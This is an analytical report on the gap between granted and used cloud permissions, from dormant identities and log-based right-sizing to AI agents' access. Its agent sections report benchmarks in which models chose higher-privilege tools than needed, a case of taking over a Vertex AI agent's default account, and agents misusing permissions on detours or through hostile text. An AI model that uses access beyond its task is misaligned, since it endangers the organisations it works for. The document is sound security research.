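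Emergency administrator accounts normally belong to people, but they present the same problem and have more power. Microsoft recommends at least two, each permanently assigned the Global Administrator role, which has extensive control over an organization's Microsoft identity system. It warns against letting an automated cleanup remove their credentials for lack of use. It also tells customers to test the accounts at least every 90 days, so an account that appears dormant has probably missed a test and should be tested rather than deleted.

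A role created last week may have a gap of 100% only because its program hasn't run yet. Microsoft exempts applications created within the past 90 days, and Sysdig's *Optimize GCP Service Account Entitlements* recommends observing an account for 90 days before reducing its permissions. The exemption also means that a role made for one afternoon's test keeps its permissions for three months without an alert.

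Some identities look dormant only because the provider's tool misses their activity. Google Cloud's *Find unused service accounts* warns that Google's tool may report an account as unused if programs use it through a bound API key. The tool also misses some activity outside Google Cloud, such as access to a company's Google Workspace data. Google therefore advises customers to check a second set of usage records before disabling an account.

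The inactivity threshold is a convention. In mid-2024, Microsoft flagged applications after 30 days without use, including ones that had never been used, but its current guidance uses 90 days. Google counts a service account as unused after 90 days, but Google Cloud's *Tools to understand service account usage* defines an account as dormant only after more than 180 days of inactivity.

### Whether to remove dormant identities first

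Sysdig considers unused accounts a low priority compared with vulnerabilities in running software. Its 2025 report acknowledges, however, that one organization's more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts might eventually lead to a security incident.

A good technical argument supports this view. An attacker can directly exploit a flaw in a running program that is reachable from the internet. A dormant AWS role has no permanent key, so the attacker must first control something that is allowed to assume the role or attach it to a machine. Several security tools also treat inactivity as a minor problem. Spectral's *Unused IAM role more than 90 days* and Aqua Security's *IAM Role Last Used* both rate it as low risk, although Aqua warns that someone could accidentally attach an old role to a new service and give it unintended access. Prowler's *Service account was used within the configured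 maximum unused period* rates unused Google service accounts as medium risk. These ratings reflect the vendors' judgment and don't measure how often attackers use dormant identities.

Sysdig offers no breach data for its ranking either. Its report cites a Google Cloud finding that weak or missing credentials were the way in for 47% of cloud environments in the first half of 2024, which shows that identities matter to attackers. But Google also found that 44.5% of incidents in the second half of 2025 began with a software vulnerability, which lends Sysdig some support. Neither figure separates dormant identities from active ones, so they can't settle the dispute.

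The usual reply to Sysdig is that removing a dormant identity takes little effort and seldom breaks anything, so a company should do it even if the risk is modest. Microsoft has shown that removal is possible on a large scale. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) reports that the company eliminated 730,000 unused applications, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts the number at 1.4 million. The campaign followed major intrusions into Microsoft's network, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*. Microsoft did not say how many removals caused a failure.

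Netflix automated the process years earlier. McPeak, a security engineer there, described a system that removed unused permissions from applications without manual work by developers. According to tl;dr sec, the system restored permissions when it detected a failure, and applications that nobody used gradually lost all their permissions. This design suits dormant identities well because nobody has to know what an application was for. McPeak gives no failure rate either, so the claim that removal "seldom breaks anything" remains plausible but unmeasured.

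Manual review takes much more work. At one minute per account, the organization with 1.6 million service accounts would need about 26,700 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person. A trial period before permanent deletion reduces the danger of mistakes, but only if it is long enough. Microsoft suggests putting an unused application into a recoverable state for 15 days. If an administrator did this to the year-end program in March, nothing would fail during the trial, and the company would discover the mistake in December.

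One advantage of leaving a dormant identity in place is that any activity from it is suspicious. Google's threat-detection service sends an alert when a dormant service account becomes active. The alert helps only if someone responds quickly, and Microsoft observes that companies monitor inactive identities less closely than active ones.

How soon a team deals with a dormant identity should depend on what the identity can do and how an attacker could reach it. A dormant role that can only view a list of machines can wait until the team has patched its exposed software. If a dormant administrator has a five-year-old key, the team should deactivate it right away, because anyone with a copy can take over the account, and deactivation takes minutes and is easy to reverse.

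## Whether an unused permission is an unneeded one

The advice to right-size identities that are still in use usually rests on four claims:

1. The identity did not use the permission during the lookback window.
2. If it did not use the permission, it does not need it.
3. Removing an unneeded permission costs little.
4. Removing it lowers the risk of harm.

Security tools let a user go from the first claim to removing a permission in a few clicks. Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access* describes a product in which the user selects an identity and a time period, then sees recommendations such as Keep and Remove. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) base a tool they built at AWS on the second claim. They argue that if an action never appears in the log, permission for it is "probably not necessary".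 The training site Cybr argues similarly in *Least privilege*, but makes an exception for resources that a company keeps for emergencies.

### Unlogged use and rare tasks

An identity may have used a permission that appears unused, because AWS's last-accessed data omit file reads and writes. A team can fix this by turning on the missing logs and waiting for them to collect data.

Waiting doesn't show whether the identity needs the permission. Besides yearly jobs and recovery roles, programs contain steps that run only when something goes wrong. Yeboah-Duako and Datta object to log-based methods because these methods miss code that nothing triggered. For example, the nightly program might move damaged files to a separate bucket. If no file is damaged for 90 days, the permission to move them looks unused. If the team removes it, the program will fail the next time it finds a damaged file.

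A log can also make a program seem to need more permissions than it does. If an intruder has been copying files through the program's role, a policy based on the log preserves the intruder's access. D’Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests.

Their own example shows how a policy can fit past use too closely. An instructor gives teaching assistants broad access to a storage bucket, and the tool narrows it to what they used in a practice run. The new policy covers only the folder for the fall term. If the course ran again in the spring with a new folder, the assistants would not be able to access it.

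Often, though, an unused permission is unneeded. One application in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample had 126 grants for Rekognition, AWS's image-analysis service, but its code never called the service. In another, 517 of 570 permissions belonged to a software-installation tool that the application did not need while running.

### Excess rights and withheld rights

A policy can leave an identity with rights it doesn't need or withhold rights it does need. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, defined the task of balancing the two as the Privilege Error Minimization Problem. They compared three algorithms for generating policies, using 5.2 million entries from AWS logs. Their later patent application, *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (2020), describes methods of the same kinds:

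- A naive method gives each user exactly the permissions that the user exercised during an observation period.
- A clustering method groups users who behave alike and gives each of them every permission that anyone in the group used. This should cause fewer refusals but leave more excess.
- A classifier learns from past activity to predict whether to grant each permission, using details such as the service, the type of action and the day of the week.

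To test a policy, the researchers compare it with what users do in the following period, called the operation period. Two measures capture the two errors:

precision = permissions granted and used / all permissions granted

recall = permissions granted and used / all permissions needed

Precision is 1 minus the permission gap, measured over the operation period. The vendors' percentages therefore measure only one of the two errors, not how often identities lack a permission they need.

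Suppose the nightly program will read files and write rows every night over the next year, save a summary on the first day of each quarter, and delete old files in January. Until last December it also sent messages to a queue that the company has since closed. On September 30, the developer replaces the program's policy with one that grants only the permissions in the log.

| Lookback window | Permissions granted | Needed but withheld | Granted but not needed | Precision | Recall |
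|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 180 days | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 365 days | 5 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 100% |

The 90-day policy has no permission gap, but the program fails the next day, when the quarterly summary is due. The program can run all year only under the policy with an excess permission.

Which policy is best depends on how much the company minds each error. The patent application combines precision and recall in a weighted score, whose standard form is:

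F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A high β gives more weight to recall. With β = 2, the 365-day policy scores 0.95 and the 180-day policy scores 0.79. With β = 0.5, the 180-day policy scores higher, at 0.94 against 0.83 for the 365-day policy. Sanders and Yue observe that some organizations accept more excess rights so that their staff can keep working.

### How the observation period changes the errors

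Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, tested a more flexible method on 4.7 million log events. The events came from 38 people over 16 months at a software company that used 77 AWS services and allowed its users to do everything. The method looks for patterns in details such as resource type, region and the user's location, rather than listing actions for each user. It turns these patterns into rules, favoring those that cover many logged requests and allow little else.

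A longer observation period generally meant fewer wrong refusals but more excess rights. The effect was slight for the new method, whose combined score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.9963 with 7 days of logs, 0.9993 with 30 days and 0.9987 with 60 days. The naive method could trade one error against the other only by changing the length of the period, so the researchers varied it from 3 to 120 days. With 30 days of logs, the new method wrongly refused fewer requests than the naive one did with 120 days, and it left fewer excess rights than the naive one did with 3 days.

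These scores are weaker evidence about rare tasks. The researchers counted every request when they measured wrong refusals, so frequent requests dominate the result. If the nightly program makes 1,000 requests a night and 100 deletions each January, a policy that blocks all the deletions still allows 99.97% of the year's requests. The excess rate can also mislead, because its denominator is the number of possible combinations of user, action and circumstances, which was about 510 million in most of the experiments. A rate of 0.1% would mean roughly 510,000 unneeded combinations.

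The study also provides little evidence about workload identities. Sanders and Yue removed software accounts from the data because their activity was "very consistent", which made it easy to derive good policies for them directly from the logs. Deriving policies for people was harder. Active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the full 16 months, although the group of users also changed. If software is as consistent as the researchers found, right-sizing should work better for programs than for employees. But they published no error rates for programs, and one company's programs may not be typical.

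### Policies generated from logs and code

D'Antoni and colleagues tested their tool on 11 working AWS roles, using three months of logs for each. The tool kept the structure of the existing policies but narrowed the actions and resources to fit the logs. On average, it removed 76% of the permitted actions.

Policies built from the first part of each log were tested on the whole log to check for wrong refusals. With the first 5% of requests, the policies for six roles already allowed everything. With the first 10%, one role's policy allowed only 62% of all requests, or about 58% of those not used to build it, since it must allow the ones that were. Some programs caused refusals by creating resources or writing data early in the log, then deleting or moving them later. With half the log, every policy allowed every request. That is encouraging for regular work, but a three-month log can miss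 a task that happens once a year, and the test can't detect the omission because it uses the same log.

AWS's policy generator uses at most 90 days of activity, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the generated policies may be too strict and suggests loosening them by hand. AWS's *Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer* describes a way to add custom rules automatically each time the tool generates a policy. The developer of the nightly program could add a rule for the January deletion this way, if someone remembers it.

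Analyzing source code avoids the problem of rare tasks, since the code for the January deletion exists all year, but it can still miss permissions that a function needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran the functions of five applications under both the original policies and the reduced ones. In a simulated AWS environment, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. On AWS itself, only 21 did, mostly because one application would not deploy there under either policy. The researchers traced only one failure to a permission they had wrongly removed. The function made a call through another developer's code, where their tool could not detect it.

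*IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS tool that also reads source code. The tool has to handle permissions that appear nowhere in the code. For example, if a program uploads a file to an encrypted bucket, S3 requests an encryption key from AWS's key service on the program's behalf, and the program needs permission for that request too. The generated policies were sufficient for 9 of 10 small test applications and for 11 of the 12 parts of a larger chatbot application. On average, they allowed about 60% fewer permissions than policies written by an expert developer.

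The tool always produces the same policy from the same code, unless AWS's reference data change. The researchers found AI coding assistants less predictable. Some of the assistants' policies lacked necessary permissions, some set overly narrow limits, and some contained conditions that don't exist in AWS.

Logs and code fail in different ways, so it makes sense to check both. A permission that appears in neither is a much better candidate for removal than one that is only absent from 90 days of logs.

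### The cost of removal

Even if nearly every unused permission is unneeded, removing many at once can be risky. Suppose each unused permission has a 0.1% chance of being needed in the coming year, independently of the others. If a team removes *n* of them, the chance that it removes at least one needed permission is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 permissions, that is 63%. The real chance is probably lower, because needed permissions tend to belong to services the program already uses, while many of the unused ones belong to services it has never used. This suggests reviewing whole services first. A reviewer can decide on all 126 Rekognition permissions by asking whether the application analyzes images. It takes longer to decide whether a storage program will ever need to delete a file.

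The cost of a mistake varies too. If the nightly program can't save its summary, someone restores the permission in the morning. If a hospital's backup program can't read its backups during an outage, the delay may do more damage than the excess permission ever would have. Removal is worthwhile when:

expected reduction in harm > cost of review + (chance that the permission is needed × cost of the failure)

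Automation reduces the work of review but doesn't eliminate it. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) says that generating policies from logs takes time and programming skill, and that a company has to repeat the work as new logs arrive. The tools can also make serious errors. When D’Antoni and colleagues built a tool that started from lists of unused permissions, its first setting produced, for every test role, a rule that would have blocked all requests. After they changed the setting, the tool cut the permitted actions by 57% on average.

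The claim that removing permissions does little harm is therefore reasonable for services a program never uses, but weak for rarely used permissions on services it depends on. The tests by AWS and by Yeboah-Duako and Datta involved a handful of roles and applications, so we can't tell from them how often right-sizing causes failures in ordinary companies.

### Weighting permissions by the harm they allow

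Suppose an inventory program uses two permissions every day but also holds 10,000 unused permissions to view settings and an unused right to edit its own policy. Removing the right to edit its policy can reduce risk more than removing all 10,000 permissions to view settings.

| Change | Permission gap afterward | What an intruder could control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | The whole account |
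| Remove the 10,000 viewing permissions | 33% | The whole account |
| Remove the right to edit the policy | 99.98% | What the program can already view and do |

Removing the viewing permissions makes the gap much smaller but achieves almost nothing, because an intruder who can edit the policy could restore them all. Removing the right to edit the policy keeps the intruder from taking over the account, even though it barely changes the gap.

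A simple remedy would be to give each permission a number of points for sensitivity and add them up. If viewing a setting scores 1, the right to edit the policy must score more than 10,000 to come out ahead here. But no fixed score is right everywhere. If the program also had an administrator role, removing its right to edit the policy would change little unless the team removed the role as well. It is more accurate to compare the harm possible before and after a removal:

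reduction in possible harm = *H*(*G*) − *H*(*G* without *R*)

*G* is the set of permissions the identity holds, *R* is the set the team removes, and *H* is the worst damage someone could do with a set of permissions and everything obtainable through them.

*H* also depends on the data within reach. Two programs may each have one unneeded permission to read a bucket. If one bucket holds product photos from a public website and the other holds 50 million customer records, counting permissions ranks the programs equally, but weighting by data ranks the second much higher. To weight by data, a company has to know what its buckets contain and decide how to compare stolen records with deleted ones.

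Accounting for the likelihood of an attack can change the ranking again. Suppose a public web server has a 2% chance per year of being compromised, and an intruder could do $1 million of damage. A well-isolated administrator script has a 0.01% chance, with possible damage of $50 million. The expected annual losses are $20,000 and $5,000, so the web server comes first even though the script is more powerful. Such probabilities are hard to estimate, however. A company that can't survive a $50 million loss may also sensibly start with the script.

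Yeboah-Duako and Datta weight permissions roughly, by sorting them according to how an attacker might use them. They found permissions for privilege escalation in 93 applications, at most 19 of which needed them. At most another 12 applications had unneeded permissions for hiding an attack, such as switching off logging. A team working through the sample could start with these instead of all 376 applications that had some excess. The paper gives the 93 applications as 18.8% of the sample, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%. The researchers sorted permissions by keyword, which can't reveal chains of individually harmless permissions that together lead to full control.

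### Whether a larger gap leads to more harm

Removing a permission limits what an intruder or a faulty program can do, as long as neither can get it back. This follows from how access control works, but it doesn't show that a company with a 98% gap suffers more breaches, or worse ones, than a company with a 90% gap, and there is little evidence that it does.

Excess access can increase the damage from a breach. *7 Steps to Avoid the Top Cloud Access Risks* (Morag, 2020) reports that attackers in the Capital One breach exploited a flaw in a web firewall and obtained data on 106 million customers and applicants. Yeboah-Duako and Datta blame wildcards that opened more than 700 storage buckets. A count of unused actions could have missed this danger because it doesn't measure how many buckets a program can read.

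*Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025) cites other well-known cases, in which policy errors exposed the records of more than 2 million Dow Jones customers and 14 million Verizon customers. Those errors opened data to the public, so they don't show what happens when a program holds permissions it never uses. Help Net Security's *How to implement least privilege in the cloud* reports a survey in which 241 industry experts named misconfiguration as a leading cause of data breaches, but misconfiguration includes much more than excess permissions.

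The vendors' percentages measure permissions and identities, not later losses, so they don't show whether companies with larger gaps have more breaches. Even if they do, the gap might not be the cause. A company that neglects its permissions may also neglect software updates and leave old keys in use, and attackers could get in through those failings instead.

Measuring the benefit of fewer privileges is difficult outside the cloud too. In *PrivAnalyzer*, Criswell, Zhou and colleagues (2019) wrote that no method existed for measuring how much Linux programs reduce the risk of privilege escalation by giving up privileges they no longer need, and they built a tool to measure it.

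A useful study of cloud identities would record what each identity could reach before any attack, then compare the losses from similar intrusions. It would have to separate the effect of the gap between granted and used permissions from the effects of data sensitivity and the company's other defenses. A randomized trial would provide stronger evidence. A large company could remove unused permissions from a randomly chosen half of its comparable workloads, run the same simulated attacks against both halves, and count the workload failures that the removals caused.

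## What has been measured about AI agents' permissions

No large study appears to have compared what AI agents in production were allowed to do with what they did. Tenable has scanned many companies' clouds for powerful roles that AI services can assume. Researchers have examined the default identities that come with agent platforms, mainly on Google Cloud. Two security companies, Oso and Cyera, have measured how people use their permissions in business applications, and they expect agents to inherit those permissions. Several studies examine what agents do, but most are simulations, and the largest set of real logs doesn't include the agents' permissions.

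### Roles that AI services may assume

An AI service that is allowed to assume an AWS role can use all of the role's permissions. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organizations had roles with critical or high excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could assume. According to Tenable's blog post on the report, 13% of organizations had such roles with critical excessive permissions.

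The same post later describes the 18% as organizations whose AI services have administrative permissions. This overstates the finding, because the 18% also includes high-severity roles. The 13% is the better figure for roles with administrator rights or a path to them.

Both numbers count organizations, so one such role is enough for an organization to be included. They may understate the problem among companies that use AI heavily. In Datadog's data, only 13% of organizations on AWS used services such as Bedrock in September 2025, around the time of Tenable's scans. If Tenable's sample was similar and its 18% is a share of all organizations, the share among those using AI services could be much higher.

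Tenable also published 73% for Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and running machine-learning models, and 70% for Bedrock agents. It has described these two figures in three ways:

- One passage of Tenable's report presents them as shares of organizations that have abandoned default execution roles.
- Another passage says that over 70% of the default execution roles for the two services are inactive.
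- The blog post says that 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of Bedrock agent roles are inactive, without the word "default".

An execution role is the role a service uses when it runs a customer's work. The figures are most likely shares of default execution roles, since two of the three descriptions count roles and both passages in the report mention only default ones. Counting only default roles can give a much higher inactivity rate. Suppose a company has one default role and nine roles it wrote for its agents, and it follows good practice by running every agent under its own narrow role. The default role is then unused, so the inactivity rate is 100% for default roles but 10% for all the company's roles. The company should still delete the default role, but the 100% rate doesn't show that it neglected its agents' permissions.

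These figures don't measure what any agent did. The 18% refers to roles that a service could assume, whether or not it ever has. An inactive role is one no agent has used recently, and much of the work on SageMaker doesn't involve agents.

### Default identities on agent platforms

Unit 42's *Double Agents* examines the account that an AI agent received by default on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems. The account was a service agent, which Google creates and manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources. Unit 42 deployed a test agent and found that whoever controlled it could act as this account, which could list and read the files in every storage bucket in the customer's project.

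Four storage permissions were enough to give the account this reach, so counting permissions would barely reveal the problem. Whether they are excessive depends on the agent's task. An agent that searches all the company's documents may need all four, but an agent that answers questions about a shop's opening hours needs none of them.

Unit 42 also found that the agent's tokens had scopes broad enough to cover Gmail and Google Drive, but the account lacked the additional permissions needed to read anything there. The account could download some of Google's private software, but Google confirmed that the account could not alter the versions in production.

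After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google changed part of the deployment process and revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses. It advised customers to supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. When XM Cyber, another security company, reported other ways to take over service agents on Vertex AI, Google replied that the services were "working as intended". The broad access was therefore at least partly a design choice, which customers can override.

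Google has since added a third option. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* describes the choices for agents on what it now calls Agent Runtime:

| Identity | Agents that use it | Permissions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Default service agent | All agents without another identity | A role that Google defines for deployed agents |
| Custom service account | Any agents the customer assigns to it | Whatever the customer grants |
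| Agent identity | One agent | Basic logging, calls to models, and the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes |

Google recommends the agent identity, but developers who don't choose an identity get the shared default account. Google Cloud gives a similar reason for using a custom account in its guide to training and prediction jobs. The platform's default service agent can access BigQuery and Cloud Storage, and a job may need less access.

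The choice of identity also determines whether anyone can measure the gap between an agent's granted and used permissions. If five agents share an account, its log combines their activity, as it would for the five functions in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's example. If each agent has its own identity, the customer can compare that agent's grants with its activity. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the logs also show both the agent and the user when an agent acts on a user's behalf.

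Unit 42's research shows what one default account could do but doesn't measure how many agents run with it. The closest published count is for Vertex AI notebooks, which are workspaces where a person writes and runs code. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* found that 77% of organizations with these notebooks had at least one that used the default Compute Engine service account, which may automatically receive the Editor role. Tenable explains in a blog post that the figure covers organizations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, the notebook product. It suggests that customers often keep Google's defaults, but it can't be used as an estimate for agents because they have a different default account.

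### Permissions that agents may inherit from people

Some agents work under a person's identity and can do whatever that person can do. Oso, which sells software for controlling access within applications, and Cyera, a data-security company, studied 2.4 million human users with 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 per user. They reported that these users exercised 4% of their permissions over 90 days.

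Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* defines a permission as an action on a type of resource, so someone who is allowed to read 500 sales records and opens one of them has used 100% of that permission. Oso measured access to individual resources separately. Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, reports in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

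The figure of 4% appears in the study with two meanings. Oso uses it for the share of granted permissions that people exercised. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) also uses it for people: in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything at all during the 90 days, and those workers used 17% of their permissions. If these numbers held in every application and everyone had equally many permissions, the share of permissions used would be:

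4% × 17% ≈ 0.7%

That is about 10 permissions per worker, whereas 4% would be 60. Both figures can be right if a few applications are much busier than the rest. For the overall share to reach 4%, active users would have to hold nearly a quarter of all the permissions. Someone may instead have mistaken a share of workers for a share of permissions, as happened in the retelling of Sonrai's 92%.

Cyera also states that 13% of the workforce can reach regulated data and that 31% can modify or delete it. This can't be right as written, because anyone who can modify or delete data can also reach it. Neray's version resolves the contradiction, since his 31% refers to sensitive data, a broader category.

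The study covers people using business applications such as Salesforce, which manages customer records. It doesn't cover cloud workloads, so its 4% can't be used to confirm or update Microsoft's 3% for workload identities. Oso's definition of a user allows for services and AI agents, and the data may include some, but both companies describe the sample as workers and neither reports results for agents separately.

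The result extends to agents only if an agent receives a person's full permissions and then uses more of them than the person did. The study measured neither. For the first condition, Oso cites research by the security company CyberArk in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged access controls to agents as to people. But using the same controls doesn't mean granting the same permissions, since a company could require the same approvals for both and still give an agent only two permissions.

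### What agents do with their tools

The most direct evidence comes from logs of agents at work. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of sessions in which agents worked on software projects on GitHub, nearly all of them run by GitHub's Copilot agent. Of its 28.5 million tool calls, 39.9% were file operations such as viewing, editing and searching, and 37.4% were commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Only 3.8% were operations on GitHub itself, such as reading and commenting on issues.

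These counts only roughly describe use, the U in the formula for the gap. A shell command can list a folder, delete it or send a request to a cloud provider, so the tool's name doesn't identify the permission the agent exercised. The counts also leave out G, the permissions each agent held, so an analyst can't tell whether an agent used nearly all its permissions or hardly any.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agents' logs and treats permission information as a separate item that a logging system may or may not record. A system counts as recording it only if it logs details such as granted permissions or access scopes, and the agent's identity alone isn't enough. The researchers warn more generally that a detailed log doesn't necessarily contain enough evidence for a given conclusion.

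In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software and data. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of total usage over the period. Agents therefore seem to be getting more tools that need write permission. But Stein monitored public software repositories, not the accounts of the companies that run the tools, so the study doesn't show which permissions those companies granted.

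Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, calculate the gap for a single task. A coding agent connects to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers all the user's repositories and allows about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two tools, both read-only. The gap is 95% of tools, or 99.75% of tool-repository combinations if the user has 20 repositories. These figures come from GitHub's documentation, not from logs, and the next task may need more permissions, such as write access to repair a program.

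An agent can also ask for permission as it works. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, an AI company, that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts. They see this as a sign that people approve broad access to get on with their work. The percentage alone doesn't show that, because one would also expect a high approval rate if most of the requests were necessary.

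#### Simulated choices between tools

Simulations can test whether an agent uses a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, which ordinary logs do not show. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues built 544 scenarios, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Any of the six could complete the task. They made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors, then observed the agent for up to five turns. They counted a violation if the agent used a higher-privilege tool while it still had a suitable lower-privilege tool to try.

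Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Rates tended to be higher for infrastructure tasks, the closest to cloud administration. GPT-5.2, for example, reached 14.3% on those tasks.

The tool failures explain much of GPT-5.2's result. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 of the 544 scenarios, or 0.9%. It did so after trying one weaker tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that has seen two tools fail might reasonably doubt the third, but the benchmark counts the switch as a violation. The finding is still relevant to real systems, where connections fail and a broad grant leaves the more powerful tool available.

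*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, found that models used unnecessary privilege without any attack or trick. When a request concerned several items, models tended to choose a tool that worked across many resources instead of using a narrower tool once for each item. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) is closer to practice because its test environment connects agents to ten real MCP servers, with 122 privilege-sensitive tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases and personal data. However, the researchers generated its 100 ordinary requests and 50 attempts to hijack the agent, so these are not a sample of what companies ask agents to do.

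These tests measure how models choose among the tools they have. Given the same permissions, an agent that always picks the narrowest tool has a larger permission gap than a careless agent that uses every powerful tool, because it leaves its broad permissions unused. Neither the benchmarks nor the gap alone shows whether an agent has the right permissions.

### Teleport's survey of incidents

A widely repeated claim about the consequences of excessive access comes from Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure. *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (Teleport, 2026) found an incident rate of 76% among organizations with over-privileged AI systems and 17% among those that gave their systems only the access they needed. Teleport's press release (2026) described this roughly 4.5-fold difference as 4.5 times as many incidents and said that over-privileged systems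 "drive" the higher rate.

A market-research firm interviewed 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025. They worked in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Respondents described their organizations from memory, and nobody checked permissions or logs. The percentages show how many organizations reported an incident, not how many incidents each had, and they appear to include suspected incidents. In the whole sample, 35% of organizations had a confirmed AI-related incident, and another 24% suspected one but couldn't prove it.

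Teleport probably counted respondents as "over-privileged" if they said their AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same job. Incident rates of 76% in the over-privileged group, 17% in the other group and 59% overall imply that the over-privileged group made up about 71% of the sample. That almost exactly matches the 70% who said their systems had more access than a person would, including the 51% who said "slightly" more. This definition is less strict than it sounds, because a system that looks for security incidents across every account may need more access than any one analyst.

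This would leave about 61 organizations in the comparison group, roughly 10 of which reported an incident. If the 205 were a random sample, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 2.5 and 8. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but several other things could:

- Companies that use AI more widely may both grant it more access and have more opportunities for incidents.
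- Industries differ. The incident rate was 84% in financial services and 79% in software, and companies there may also give AI broader access.
- A respondent whose company has had an incident may conclude afterward that the system had too much access.
- Companies that monitor their systems closely may discover more incidents and more excess permissions.

The survey's correlations don't establish causes. Organizations confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the others. Confidence probably doesn't cause most of those incidents. It may be more common in companies that use AI heavily, and the same could be true of broad access. Teleport calls excessive access the most predictive factor it found, but it published only a separate comparison for each factor, without adjusting for the others.

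The survey also covers more than agents. Its definition of AI in infrastructure includes agentic systems, compliance automation, incident detection and chat tools that answer employees' questions. To test Teleport's claim for agents, researchers would have to record each agent's permissions before any incident, then compare agents that do similar work with different amounts of access.

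## What the gap implies for AI agents with broad access

Nobody appears to have measured whether agents do more harm than ordinary programs with the same permissions, so the view that the permission gap is more dangerous for agents rests mainly on an argument:

1. Cloud identities hold many permissions that they don't use.
2. Ordinary software leaves them unused because its code never calls them.
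3. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, so it may use any permission it holds, whether through error, a misread instruction or hostile text.
4. The same grant therefore carries more risk when an agent holds it.

Oso similarly argues that judgment and working hours limit what people do with excess access. A script has no judgment, but its code limits what it does even more tightly.

### A script and an agent with the same role

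Suppose a role holds 1,000 permissions and a nightly script uses 12 of them. The gap, or the share of permissions that go unused, is 98.8%. The company then replaces the script with an agent that does the same job and also answers requests from staff. In 90 days the agent uses 140 permissions, and the gap falls to 86%.

The measured gap is smaller, but nobody has removed a permission, and more can go wrong. The agent can mistakenly misuse any permission that its tools can reach, whereas the script can misuse only the 12 permissions that its code calls.

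Suppose also that the agent's tasks required only 60 of the 140 permissions. It used the other 80 on detours, such as opening every storage bucket to find one file or changing a network rule after a connection failed. If the company cuts the role down to the permissions in the log, the agent keeps all 140.

| Identity | Permissions held | Used in 90 days | Gap | Held but needed for no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
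| Script | 1,000 | 12 | 98.8% | 988 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 140 | 86% | 940 |
| Agent after right-sizing | 140 | 140 | 0% | 80 |

Right-sizing still helps, since it removes 860 permissions. But it lets the agent permanently keep 80 permissions it used only by accident, and the right to change network rules may be more dangerous than most of what was removed. For ordinary software, the main worry is that the log omits something the program needs, but an agent's log can also include things the agent never needed.

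### Objections to the argument

The published gaps mostly describe ordinary workloads and people, while an agent may have only narrow permissions, as Google recommends. An agent that holds five permissions and needs all five has no excess permissions to misuse. The argument therefore applies only to agents with broad access. Nobody knows how common these are, because Tenable counted roles that AI services could assume, not agents.

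Access that starts narrow can also widen. Microsoft (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role because its work seems to require nothing more. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta's analysis of source code supports the claim about ordinary software. But an attacker who can run code inside an application is not limited to the calls its developer wrote. Unused permissions were dangerous before agents existed, and an agent adds to that danger. For small probabilities, the expected yearly loss from one unneeded permission is roughly:

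(chance that an intruder misuses it + chance that the program itself misuses it) × damage

The proportion by which an agent increases the expected loss from a permission depends on how exposed the identity already was. Suppose the permission allows someone to delete a bucket, which would cost the company $1 million, and an intruder has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so. If a script holds the permission and never uses it, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If an agent holds it instead and carries out 1,000 tasks a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly deleting the bucket each time, it adds about a 1% chance of deletion per year, and the expected loss rises to about $11,000. On a badly protected server where the intruder's chance is 5%, the same agent raises the expected loss from $50,000 to about $60,000.

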